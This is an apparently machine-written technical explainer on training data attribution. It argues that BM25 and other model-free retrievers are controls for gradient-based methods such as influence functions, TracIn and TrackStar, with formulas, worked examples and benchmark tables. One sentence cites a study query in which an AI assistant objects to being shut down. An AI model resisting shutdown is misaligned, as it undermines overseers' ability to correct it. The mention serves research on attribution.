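# BM25 and other retrieval baselines as controls for training data attribution

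## Training data attribution and the case for a baseline that ignores the model

Training data attribution scores the documents in a model's training set by how much each one contributed to a particular output. If a language model completes "Ricky Gervais works as" with "actor", some of the text it trained on made that completion likely, and an attribution method is meant to identify that text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) mentions practical uses such as debugging a model and compensating the people who hold the rights to its training text.

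Most attribution methods compare gradients. A document's gradient lists, for each model parameter, how fast the model's error on that document changes as that parameter changes. BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, doesn't use the model at all. Yet it has matched or beaten gradient-based methods on several benchmarks, especially in fact tracing, the search for the training documents that taught a model a particular fact. This makes BM25 a good control for testing gradient-based methods.

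### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a trained model, its training documents and a query. The query is the prompt together with either the output whose origin one wants to know or the correct answer. In the example above, the query is the whole string "Ricky Gervais works as: actor", because computing a gradient requires a target to measure error against. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the method's output as one real number for each training document, indicating how important that document is to the model's output on the query. Sorting the documents by this number ranks them, and those at the top are the query's proponents.

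The documents that a method ranks are its candidate pool, which can be very large. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web text, then scored all 365 million C4 passages against each of about 5,400 factual queries. Others reduce the pool before ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, sampled five million sentences.

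### Factual support and causal influence

A high rank can mean two different things. One is factual support, where the document states or entails the fact in the query. For the Gervais query, Chang and colleagues found a fan's blog post that describes him as a British actor, director and writer. A reader can see that the post supports the answer without knowing anything about the model.

The other is causal influence, which is how the model's output would change if the document were added to or removed from the training data. If retraining the model without the blog post lowered the probability of "actor", the post would have causal influence on that answer. Reading the post can't show whether this would happen, because thousands of other pages presumably call Gervais an actor too, and losing one of them may change next to nothing. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating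 Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of several copies of an example is likely to have no effect, even when the copies together matter a great deal.

More surprisingly, a passage can influence an answer without supporting it. Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and it correctly answered Dutch. The passage that their method ranked first is a genealogical entry that lists his birth in Amsterdam, his parents, his marriage and his death, but doesn't mention a language. Training on it could plausibly make "Dutch" more likely, but Chang and colleagues did not retrain the model without this passage, so its influence is an estimate. Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain (much smaller) models on filtered text. They report that removing sentences about Warsaw, which contain no information about the Czech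 Republic, could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital. Their explanation is that Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" only for factual support and "influence" for causal effect, while "training data attribution" covers methods that aim at either.

### Influence functions

The natural test of a document's causal influence is to remove it, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how the model's loss on the query changes. (The loss is the model's error, here the negative log-probability of the answer.) For a training set of *n* documents, this leave-one-out test takes *n* further training runs, which is impractical for a language model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied a classic approximation from statistics to neural networks.

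It works as follows. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all documents. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average. The minimum shifts. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives the rate of the shift:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

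Here $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the query $q$ turns a shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss. Removing the document is the case $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the minus signs cancel. Dropping the constant $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking, leaves the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

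A positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the query. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes this as an expected drop in the model's confidence. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they give the effect of adding weight to a document.

The query gradient on the left shows which parameters matter for the query's answer. The document gradient on the right gives the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. If the two gradients had no parameters in common and the Hessian were diagonal, the score would be zero.

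The inverse Hessian corrects for how freely each parameter can move. For example, a model might have two parameters and a query gradient of (1, 1), with a gradient of (2, 0) for document A and (0, 1) for document B. Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the training loss has a second derivative of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, dividing by these curvatures changes the scores to 0.5 for A and 2 for B, which ranks B first. Steep curvature means that moving the parameter would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training set, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points.

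Koh and Liang tested the predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing training images one at a time and retraining. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Language models are a harder case because the derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and large networks meet neither condition. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the score as a local approximation of where the parameters would settle if one gave the document more weight while penalising any departure from the trained model's outputs and weights. They checked their scores against that quantity but left open how well it captures what happens in real training.

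### TracIn and representation similarity

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. One step of gradient descent on document $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on the query by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Add up these amounts over every step that used the document and the total is the document's share of what the model learned about the query. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the usable version sums over $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

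$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_i)$$

A positive sum means the document lowered the query's loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that relying on a few checkpoints can reduce accuracy.

TracIn measures something slightly different from leave-one-out. It divides up the credit for a completed training run, so ten copies of a sentence can each receive a share, whereas all ten might score near zero under leave-one-out. Documents with very large gradients score high for almost any query. To correct for this, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) scales every gradient to length one, which turns the dot product into a cosine.

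Representation similarity drops gradients altogether. It feeds the document and the query through the model, takes the activations of an inner layer (the hidden states), averages them into one vector $h$ for each text, and compares the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(z,q) = \frac{h(z)^\top h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how similarly the model represents two texts, and its formula includes nothing about training. That similarity may be unrelated to whether one text shaped the model's answer to the other. Park and colleagues class the score as a heuristic.

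For large language models, even storing the gradients is a problem, and using the full Hessian is infeasible because with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries. Three approximations are common, and they differ mainly in what they use instead of the full Hessian.

- TRAK projects each gradient at random onto far fewer dimensions, then uses the matrix of products of those shortened gradients as its curvature estimate.
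- EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues ran on models of up to 52 billion parameters, gives each layer its own curvature matrix, builds it from two small matrices (for the layer's inputs and for the gradients at its outputs), and refits the amount of curvature along each direction.
- TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, divides each gradient entry by its typical size, projects as TRAK does, and corrects with a mix of gradient statistics from training documents and queries, so that directions common to all the queries count for less.

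### Scoring a ranking

To compare methods one needs correct answers, which in fact tracing are usually the documents that state the fact. Suppose the query is "Warsaw is the capital of: Poland", the candidate pool holds five documents, and two of them state the fact. A method returns this ranking:

| Rank | Document | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of Polish football clubs | No |
| 2 | Encyclopedia entry on Poland and its capital, Warsaw | Yes |
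| 3 | Railway timetable from Warsaw to Kraków | No |
| 4 | Article on the capital of Germany | No |
| 5 | News report from "the Polish capital, Warsaw" | Yes |

A query's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of its first correct document, so it is 1/2 if that document is ranked second. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries. If a second query has a correct document in first place, the MRR over the two is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

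Recall at *k* is the share of the correct documents that appear in the top *k*. The top three contain one of the two correct documents, so recall at 3 is 1/2. Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* that is correct, so precision at 3 is 1/3. Moving the news report up to third place would raise recall at 3 to 1 and precision at 3 to 2/3, but leave the reciprocal rank unchanged. The definition of recall varies between papers. Chang and colleagues count the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top ten. By that definition, with a cutoff of three, the ranking in the table already scores 1.

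The meaning of all these numbers depends on the labels. The list of football clubs may well have made the model more likely to say "Poland", but it still counts as a miss under these labels.

### What a model-free control adds

A model-free baseline does for attribution what a placebo group does for a drug trial. The placebo group shows how much patients improve without the drug, and researchers can credit the drug only with improvement beyond that. The baseline ranks the same candidate pool for the same queries, and the experimenter scores it against the same labels, but it has no access to the outputs, gradients or activations of the model under study. Its score shows how much of the benchmark can be solved from the texts alone. Akyürek and colleagues included BM25 to measure how well fact tracing works without any access to a model.

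Koh and Liang made this kind of comparison for an image classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They compared influence scores with pixel similarity, which can be computed without training a model. The two disagreed badly. Some training images of a 7 made the model worse at classifying another 7, and pixel similarity could not identify them. This was decent evidence that the influence scores contained information about the model.

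With text, the obvious thing to control for is shared words. Grosse and colleagues found that, for a query in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the top 20 influential sequences for an 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with it in meaning. A gradient-based method that mostly matched words would score well on any benchmark where shared words are enough to identify the right examples, and without a word-matching baseline for comparison, nobody could tell that this was the reason.

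BM25 is one of several such baselines. Chang and colleagues also ran Gecko, a neural network that turns texts into vectors for search. Gecko counts as model-free here because it is separate from the model whose output they were tracing. A method that beats BM25 but loses to Gecko may only be better than BM25 at matching text.

If a gradient-based method ties with the baseline on MRR, the score gives no reason to think the gradients helped. The tie doesn't prove that the method is just matching words, though, because two methods can reach the same MRR with different documents.

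Another, more basic reason to expect a text-only method to do well in fact tracing is that the labels depend on whether a document states a fact, which a perfect reader could judge without access to the model. Causal influence, by contrast, depends on the model. If one model is trained with a document and another without it, the document's influence on them differs, but BM25 returns the same ranking for both.

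## How BM25 scores a training document

BM25 first reduces each document to a bag of words, which lists how many times each word occurs and ignores word order. It does the same to the query, which consists of the prompt and the answer, and treats the answer as ordinary text even if the model under study wrote it. The score is a sum over the words that the document shares with the query, so a document with no shared words scores zero.

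This makes BM25 very fast. A search engine can store, for each word, a list of the documents that contain it, and then score only the documents on the lists for the query's words. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) reports that Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, took between 52 and 120 milliseconds per query on three collections of news articles, using a four-core desktop computer. Gradient-based scores take far more computation. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing EK-FAC scores for one prompt over 100,000 documents took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, with a model of about a billion parameters.

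### The formula

For a document $z$ and a query $q$, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(z,q) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(t,z)}{f(t,z) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|z|}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(t,z)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $|z|$ is the document's length in words, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length in the candidate pool. The pool holds $N$ documents, and $n_t$ of them contain $t$. The experimenter chooses $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, and $b$, usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

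Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. The expression inside the logarithm simplifies to $(N+1)/(n_t+0.5)$, so the weight is nearly the logarithm of $N/n_t$. A word found in one out of ten documents has a weight of about 2.3, and a word found in one out of a thousand has a weight of about 6.9. Because the counts come from the candidate pool, changing the pool changes the weights. In a pool of only documents about Marie Curie, the word "Curie" would have almost no weight.

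The fraction determines how much repeating a word adds to the score. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, it equals 1 if the word occurs once, 1.38 if it occurs twice and 1.96 if it occurs ten times. It can never exceed $k_1+1$, which is 2.2. The assumption is that a few occurrences are enough to show that a document is about something, and further ones add little. Raising $k_1$ makes the fraction level off more slowly as the word is repeated. If $k_1 = 0$, the fraction is 1 however many times the word occurs.

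The bracket in the denominator corrects for length, since a long document has more chances to contain any given word. Setting $b = 0$ turns off the correction. With $b = 1$, a word that occurs twice in a document of double the average length counts the same as a word that occurs once in one of average length.

BM25 came out of Okapi, a search system at City University in London. Okapi took part in TREC, a conference series where research groups tested their search engines on shared collections. City's first entry ignored repeated words and document length, and did poorly. Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994) later noted in *Okapi at TREC-3* that such simple weighting tended to favour long documents, few of which were relevant. Their next two formulas, BM11 and BM15, both had saturation, but only BM11 adjusted the word counts for length. BM11 treated long documents as merely wordier, so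 it could overcorrect for those that were long because they covered more ground. BM25 mixes the two formulas, with $b = 1$ giving BM11 and $b = 0$ giving BM15. Robertson and colleagues usually set $b$ to around 0.75 and reported slight improvements, though this added "another parameter to be guessed".

### A worked example

Suppose the candidate pool holds 1,000,000 sentences, of which 200 contain "Curie", 5,000 contain "Warsaw" and 80,000 contain "born". The query is "Curie was born in Warsaw", with $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. "Was" and "in" are stopwords, words so common that search engines often drop them. That leaves three words, with these weights:

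$$\text{IDF(Curie)} = \ln\left(1+\frac{999{,}800.5}{200.5}\right) \approx 8.51$$

$$\text{IDF(Warsaw)} \approx 5.30 \qquad \text{IDF(born)} \approx 2.53$$

In a sentence of average length, a word that occurs once contributes exactly its IDF. If all the sentences below count as average in length, they score as follows:

| Sentence | Query words in it | Score | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Curie, born, Warsaw | 16.3 | Yes |
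| A chemist born in Warsaw later worked with Curie | Curie, born, Warsaw | 16.3 | No |
| Curie was not born in Warsaw | Curie, born, Warsaw | 16.3 | No |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Curie | 8.5 | No |
| Chopin was born near Warsaw | born, Warsaw | 7.8 | No |
| The discoverer of polonium was born in Poland's capital | born | 2.5 | Yes, in other words |

The rare name "Curie" alone supplies just over half of the full score, so a sentence about Curie's Nobel Prizes outranks one that shares both of the other words. Repeating another word can't make up for a missing name. A sentence of average length that repeated "born" indefinitely would still score below 5.6.

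The first three sentences tie because they contain the same query words, even though the second is about somebody else's birthplace and the third contradicts the query. The sentence about polonium supports the answer for a reader who knows who discovered polonium, but it ranks last. Search engines often reduce words to a common stem before matching, so that "works" and "working" count as the same word. That wouldn't help here, since "Warsaw" and "Poland's capital" share no stem.

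Length can also change the ranking. A passage that contains each of the three words once scores 16.3 at average length but 11.6 at twice that length. At a little over three times the average length, it ranks below the Nobel Prize sentence, even if it states the birthplace outright. This matters more for web pages, whose lengths vary widely, than for a pool of single sentences.

### "BM25" names a family

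Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight formulas that researchers call BM25 or have derived from it. The formula above uses Lucene's version of IDF but includes the factor $k_1+1$ in the numerator, which Lucene leaves out. Removing this factor would divide every score in the table by 2.2 without changing the ranking.

Other differences can affect the ranking. Robertson and colleagues' formula has no "1 +" inside the logarithm, so a word found in more than half of the documents gets a negative weight. If 600,000 of the million sentences contained a word, its weight would be about −0.41, and a sentence would lose points for matching it. Lucene's version gives the same word a weight of 0.51. Lucene also rounds each document's length to one of 256 values to fit it in one byte. Chang and colleagues used the version that Kamphuis and colleagues call "Lucene (accurate)", which keeps the exact lengths.

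Two variants, BM25L and BM25+, are meant to keep BM25 from penalizing long documents too much. BM25L adds a constant to the length-corrected word count before saturation. BM25+ adds a constant to the whole fraction for each query word that the document contains, so that a match always has a minimum value. Akyürek and colleagues used BM25+ with a constant of 1. With this change and the example's other settings kept the same, doubling the length of the full match would lower its score by about 15 percent instead of 29 percent. It would score below the Nobel Prize sentence only if it were more than fifty times the average length.

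For ordinary document search, the choice of variant seems to make little difference. Kamphuis and colleagues ran all eight formulas on three collections of news articles, keeping everything else the same, and found no statistically significant differences. On one collection, average precision (a measure of how near the top the relevant documents come) ranged only from 0.252 to 0.257. They remark that more mundane choices, such as which stopwords to drop, often have larger effects. This result supports comparing papers that use different variants, but it may not hold for a web corpus, because the variants differ most in how they treat length and web documents probably vary more in length than news articles.

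Implementations also differ in how they count words that occur more than once in the query. The 1994 formula had a separate setting, $k_3$, that limited the effect of repetition. Many current implementations have no limit, so a query word that occurs three times counts three times. This rarely matters for a short factual prompt, but it can when the query contains a long model output.

Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, studied a version that applies BM25's weighting to the query as well as the document. IDF is applied once for the query and once for the document, so the weights are squared and rare words dominate the score even more. In the Curie example, the name's share of the full score would rise from 52 to 68 percent. The creators of BRIGHT, a search benchmark whose long queries require reasoning, had used this version without documenting it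 clearly. Weighting the query in this way raised the average score on BRIGHT from 13.7 to 14.8 out of 100 on a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The gains were largely specific to BRIGHT and did not carry over consistently to five other groups of benchmarks.

### Other model-free rankers

TF-IDF is older and simpler than BM25. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs (the term frequency) by the word's IDF, without saturation. In its plainest form, it would give a sentence that contained "born" ten times a score of 25.3 for the Curie query, higher than the full match. BM25 would give the same sentence about 5.0 if it were of average length. Many implementations reduce this effect by representing each text as a vector of TF-IDF weights and taking the cosine between vectors, which corrects for length but still puts no ceiling on a single word's count.

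Unlike BM25, exact n-gram matching takes word order into account. It looks for documents that contain the same runs of *n* consecutive words, or n-grams, as the query. For the query "Curie was born in Warsaw", a document containing "Curie, who was born in Warsaw" matches the four-word run "was born in Warsaw" but not all five words. A long shared run is good evidence of copying, since two authors are unlikely to write the same twenty words independently, but a paraphrase may share no run with the query. Infini-gram, an index for finding strings of any length, makes such searches practical in training sets of trillions of tokens, and the tracing tool OLMoTrace relies on it.

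*DebugLM* (2026) used a looser version, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. This baseline traced a response to one of several training sets by picking the set that contained the closest training response.

MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap without comparing them in full. It cuts each text into shingles, short overlapping runs of words or tokens. The overlap, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of shingles the texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. With runs of two words, the query "Curie was born in Warsaw" has four shingles. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" has seven, including all four of the query's, so the similarity is 4/7.

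To avoid storing every shingle, MinHash uses a hash function to assign each shingle an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each of the seven shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when that shingle is one of the four they share, so the probability of a match is again 4/7. The fraction of matches across many hash functions estimates the similarity.

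*DataDignity* (2026) included MinHash among eleven retrieval baselines for tracing answers to made-up encyclopedia articles, with either the answer alone or the question and answer together as the query. MinHash is less suited than BM25 to finding facts because it gives common and rare shingles equal weight and penalizes long documents heavily. A page with 500 distinct shingles that contained the whole Curie query would have a similarity of only 4/500.

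Word matching can also detect paraphrases indirectly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) represents each text by a list of its BM25 scores against the training documents, then compares the lists. Two texts with no words in common can have similar lists if they both share words with the same training documents. For example, "Curie" and "the discoverer of polonium" would both match a page that says Curie discovered polonium.

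Dense text embeddings, which are vectors computed by a network such as Gecko, handle paraphrase more directly. The ranker sorts documents by how close their vectors are to the query's, usually by cosine. Gecko's vectors have 768 numbers each, and its developers trained it partly with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Such a model could place the polonium sentence close to the Curie query because it may have learned the connection between Curie and polonium from its own training text, whereas BM25 uses no such outside information.

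The arithmetic is the same as in representation similarity, and only the source of the vectors differs. Akyürek and colleagues took their vectors from the language model they were tracing, so their embedding method isn't model-free.

Dense embedding models vary much more in quality than versions of BM25 do. On BRIGHT, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured an average score of 13.8 for BGE-large, a general-purpose embedding model, which is about the same as ordinary BM25. Reason-Embed-4B, an embedding model trained for queries that require reasoning, scored 36.9. BRIGHT tests search rather than attribution, but with a gap this large, beating one embedding model is little evidence of how a method would perform against a stronger one.

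## Fact tracing: where BM25 beats influence methods, and why shared words are enough

Testing whether a method can trace a fact requires knowing which documents the model learned it from. Nobody knows this for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Akyürek and colleagues proposed a workaround they call novel fact injection. They fine-tuned a pretrained model (trained it further) on sentences labeled with the facts they state, then kept only the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model presumably learned those facts from the new sentences, so the sentences that state a fact can serve as the correct answers when a method tries to trace it.

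They point out two weaknesses in this reasoning. Knowing a fact is a matter of degree, since a model may already give the right answer a probability of 10 percent. A model can also infer one fact from another. Training on a sentence like "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" could lead it to answer that he was born in Hawaii, but the labels mostly cover sentences that mention Hawaii by name.

### The FTRACE-TREX benchmark

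Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, combines two existing datasets. TREx consists of Wikipedia abstracts (the opening summaries of articles) with annotations that list each sentence's facts as a subject, a relation and an object. LAMA contains short template sentences for many of the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for BBC". The researchers turned both into fill-in-the-blank exercises by hiding the subject or the object. About 448,000 TREx sentences are the training data, and about 31,000 LAMA sentences are the queries. A TREx sentence is correct for a query if its annotations include the same fact.

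The model was mT5-base, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, the correct answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3 percent of queries. Fine-tuning raised this to 47.4 percent. The main results cover queries where the correct answer was missing from the top three guesses before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards.

Computing gradients for every sentence would have taken too much compute, so the methods ranked a smaller pool of candidates for each query. Even then, TracIn took about 15 minutes per query. Each pool contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 and 200 randomly chosen sentences, half of which had the same answer as the query. This setup favours the methods that use the model, because they can only benefit from having fewer wrong sentences to rank, while BM25 gets the same score on the pool as on the full set.

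The table gives averages over three samples of 200 queries, multiplied by 100. "Pretrained" scores came from the model before fine-tuning, and "fine-tuned" scores came from the model during or after fine-tuning.

| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall at 10, fine-tuned | Recall at 10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no model) | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 60.89 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 56.02 | 57.54 |
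| Embeddings from the model | 64.29 | 60.59 | 57.89 | 54.91 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 58.52 | 67.66 | 61.72 | 61.59 |
| Same answer as the query (no model) | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 | 10.32 |

BM25's MRR is about ten points higher than that of the best alternative, which adds the TracIn and embedding scores. Akyürek and colleagues ran BM25 with its default settings and split the text at spaces. They put far more work into the other methods, trying different layers, checkpoints and ways of scaling the gradients, and reporting the best combination of layers.

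BM25 is better at getting one correct sentence to the top of the list, but it doesn't find more of the correct sentences in the top ten than TracIn and the embeddings combined. BM25 is described in the paper as ahead on both measures, and its recall is higher than that of either method alone. But the combination has a recall of 61.72 or 61.59, slightly above BM25's 60.89. With so few queries, this is best read as a tie.

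In the two TracIn rows, the method did much better on checkpoints from before the fine-tuning, when the model still couldn't answer the queries. This is odd because TracIn is supposed to add up what each document contributed during learning, so it should work best on checkpoints from the period when the model learned the fact. However, mT5's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so the model had already been trained on much of this material. Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation, where gradients shrink because the model already fits the data. Whatever the cause, it is hard to see the score of 62.38 as a record of how the model learned these facts.

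They also ran the comparison on facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining. BM25 scored 77.62, almost the same as before, and the best alternative scored 65.91. They present BM25 as a reference point that shows how much the other methods could improve, not as the best possible method for fact tracing.

### At the scale of pretraining

mT5 is a small model and FTRACE-TREX covers only its fine-tuning data. Chang and colleagues went much further by tracing facts in their own 8-billion-parameter model. They took facts from a later version of the same annotated Wikipedia data and wrote a prompt for each of 97 types of relation. A typical query is "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Then they ran the same 5,415 queries on two candidate pools.

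The first pool holds the 19.6 million sentences of the T-REx abstracts. On average, 2.5 of them state a given fact. The model had trained only on C4, so it may never have seen many of these sentences. A gradient-based method can still score an unseen sentence, but the score estimates a hypothetical effect of training on it rather than an actual one.

The second pool is C4 itself, with all 365 million passages. Nobody has annotated C4 with facts, so Chang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each retrieved passage supports the query. The model scored the passage three sentences at a time, from 0 to 1, and they accepted the passage if its highest score was at least 0.5. When they checked a sample by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13 percent and a false negative rate of 11 percent. Most errors were borderline cases, where a passage implied the fact without strictly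 entailing it.

| Method | MRR, T-REx sentences | Recall at 10, T-REx | MRR, C4 passages | Recall at 10, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.515 |

Recall here counts queries rather than documents, so it isn't comparable with the recall in the previous table.

TrackStar was the best of the gradient-based methods. On the T-REx sentences, the six others that Chang and colleagues tested had MRRs between 0.001 and 0.300. TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in the top ten out of 365 million for about half of the queries, which is impressive, but BM25 did so for 85 percent.

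Gecko beats BM25 on the T-REx sentences, but this depends on the prompt wording. Chang and colleagues wrote two more sets of prompts for the same facts. With these, BM25 scored 0.617 and 0.603, and Gecko scored 0.593 and 0.579. TrackStar dropped to 0.331 and 0.299. The order of the two model-free methods is therefore uncertain, but both outperform TrackStar by a large margin.

BM25 does better on C4 even though C4 has almost 19 times as many candidates, probably because it also has many more correct ones. For some queries, more than 100,000 passages mention both the subject and the answer, and a query gets a full reciprocal rank if any one supporting passage ranks first.

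### A rerun with newer models

In *DATE-LM*, a set of benchmarks for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the FTRACE test with three newer models. Their version is small, with 285 facts, ten supporting examples for each fact, and 5,000 unrelated examples. They fine-tuned each model on this data, then compared BM25 with representation similarity and up to five gradient-based methods.

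| MRR | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.850 |
| Representation similarity | 0.231 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.465 |

BM25's MRR was between 1.8 and 2.5 times that of the best gradient-based method, depending on the model. The best gradient-based method was plain cosine similarity between gradients for Pythia-1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and LESS, a method designed for selecting fine-tuning data, for Llama 3.2 1B. EK-FAC, with its much more careful estimate of curvature, reached only 0.197 and 0.083 on the two smaller models and was too computationally demanding to run on the largest.

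BM25 doesn't use the model, yet its scores differ across the three columns, probably because the columns cover different queries. Jiao and colleagues had each fine-tuned model answer every question five times and kept only the questions on which it behaved consistently in all five runs. Each model would then have its own subset of the 285 queries, which would change BM25's average.

This doesn't mean that BM25 generally finds facts more easily when a model knows them. Chang and colleagues used the same queries throughout and split them by whether the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly. BM25 scored 0.591 on the facts the model got right and 0.593 on those it got wrong. But in a set of at most 285 queries, leaving some out can change the average substantially. Readers can compare methods within a column of the table above, but comparing across columns mixes differences between models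 with differences between queries.

### The labels depend only on the text

In all these experiments, a document counts as correct if it states the fact in the query, so a perfect reader could get an MRR of 1 without using the model. Gradients could help only by helping to judge what a document says.

A gradient-based score also depends on factors these labels ignore, such as what else the model trained on and how well it already knew the fact. If the top-ranked document doesn't state the fact, the benchmark counts it as an error even when that document had the largest effect on the model.

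Splitting the results by whether the model answered correctly shows that the benchmark mostly tests document search and has little to do with what the model learned. The 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues answered only 32.4 percent of the full set of facts correctly. When it got a fact wrong, each method still had to find documents that support the right answer, even though the model had failed to learn the fact, or at least to produce it. TrackStar scored slightly higher on these queries (0.379) than on the ones the model got right (0.358).

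Chang and colleagues report a result that might seem to bring the two goals back together. TrackStar's MRR on the T-REx sentences rose during the training of three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and was higher for the larger models. They interpret this as a sign that more capable models rely more on documents that state the fact. In the slides for their conference talk, they drop the hedging and write that such models "rely more on training examples that actually imply individual facts".

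That may be right, but MRR measures how high TrackStar ranks the documents that state the fact, not how much the model relies on them. If larger models simply have less noisy gradients, TrackStar would get better at matching related texts, and its MRR would rise even if larger models learned from the same documents as smaller ones. Even with the largest model, TrackStar reached only 0.365 on these queries, compared with 0.592 for BM25, whose score doesn't depend on model size. Chang and colleagues also say that the most influential documents and the documents that state the fact don't appear to converge completely.

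None of this explains why BM25 in particular does so well. Labels that depend only on the text favor methods that capture its meaning. BM25 only matches words, so it can't tell "born in Warsaw" from "not born in Warsaw".

### Rare names do most of the work

In fact tracing, BM25 can usually find the relevant text by matching words alone. The query contains the subject and the answer, usually both names. Names are rare, so they have a high IDF, and a sentence that states a fact about someone normally contains that person's name.

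A made-up case shows how far this goes. Suppose that five of the 19.6 million T-REx sentences mention a little-known composer, and two of the five state the fact in the query. Now take a ranker that finds the five sentences and puts them in random order. The first correct sentence comes first with probability 2/5, second with probability 3/10, third with probability 1/5 and fourth with probability 1/10. The expected reciprocal rank is

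$$\frac{2}{5}\cdot 1+\frac{3}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\approx 0.64$$

This is higher than BM25's actual MRR of 0.592, even though the ranker only looked up a name. Many subjects in the benchmark are much more common than this composer, and a lookup would do far worse on them. But BM25 also matches words in the answer, so among sentences that mention the subject, it gives a higher score to those that also mention the answer. A sentence that mentions both is quite likely to be about the relation between them.

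Matching the answer alone isn't nearly enough, because many sentences have "BBC" as their answer but few of them mention Mishal Husain. Akyürek and colleagues included a baseline that scores training examples only by whether they have the same answer as the query. Its MRR was 14.50, against 77.55 for BM25.

The rest of the query can even get in the way. Take the Carleton College query and suppose that, in the pool of 19.6 million sentences, the words have these frequencies:

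| Word | Sentences containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Carleton | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| USA | 100,000 | 5.3 |
| College | 200,000 | 4.6 |
| following | 200,000 | 4.6 |
| country | 200,000 | 4.6 |
| located | 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

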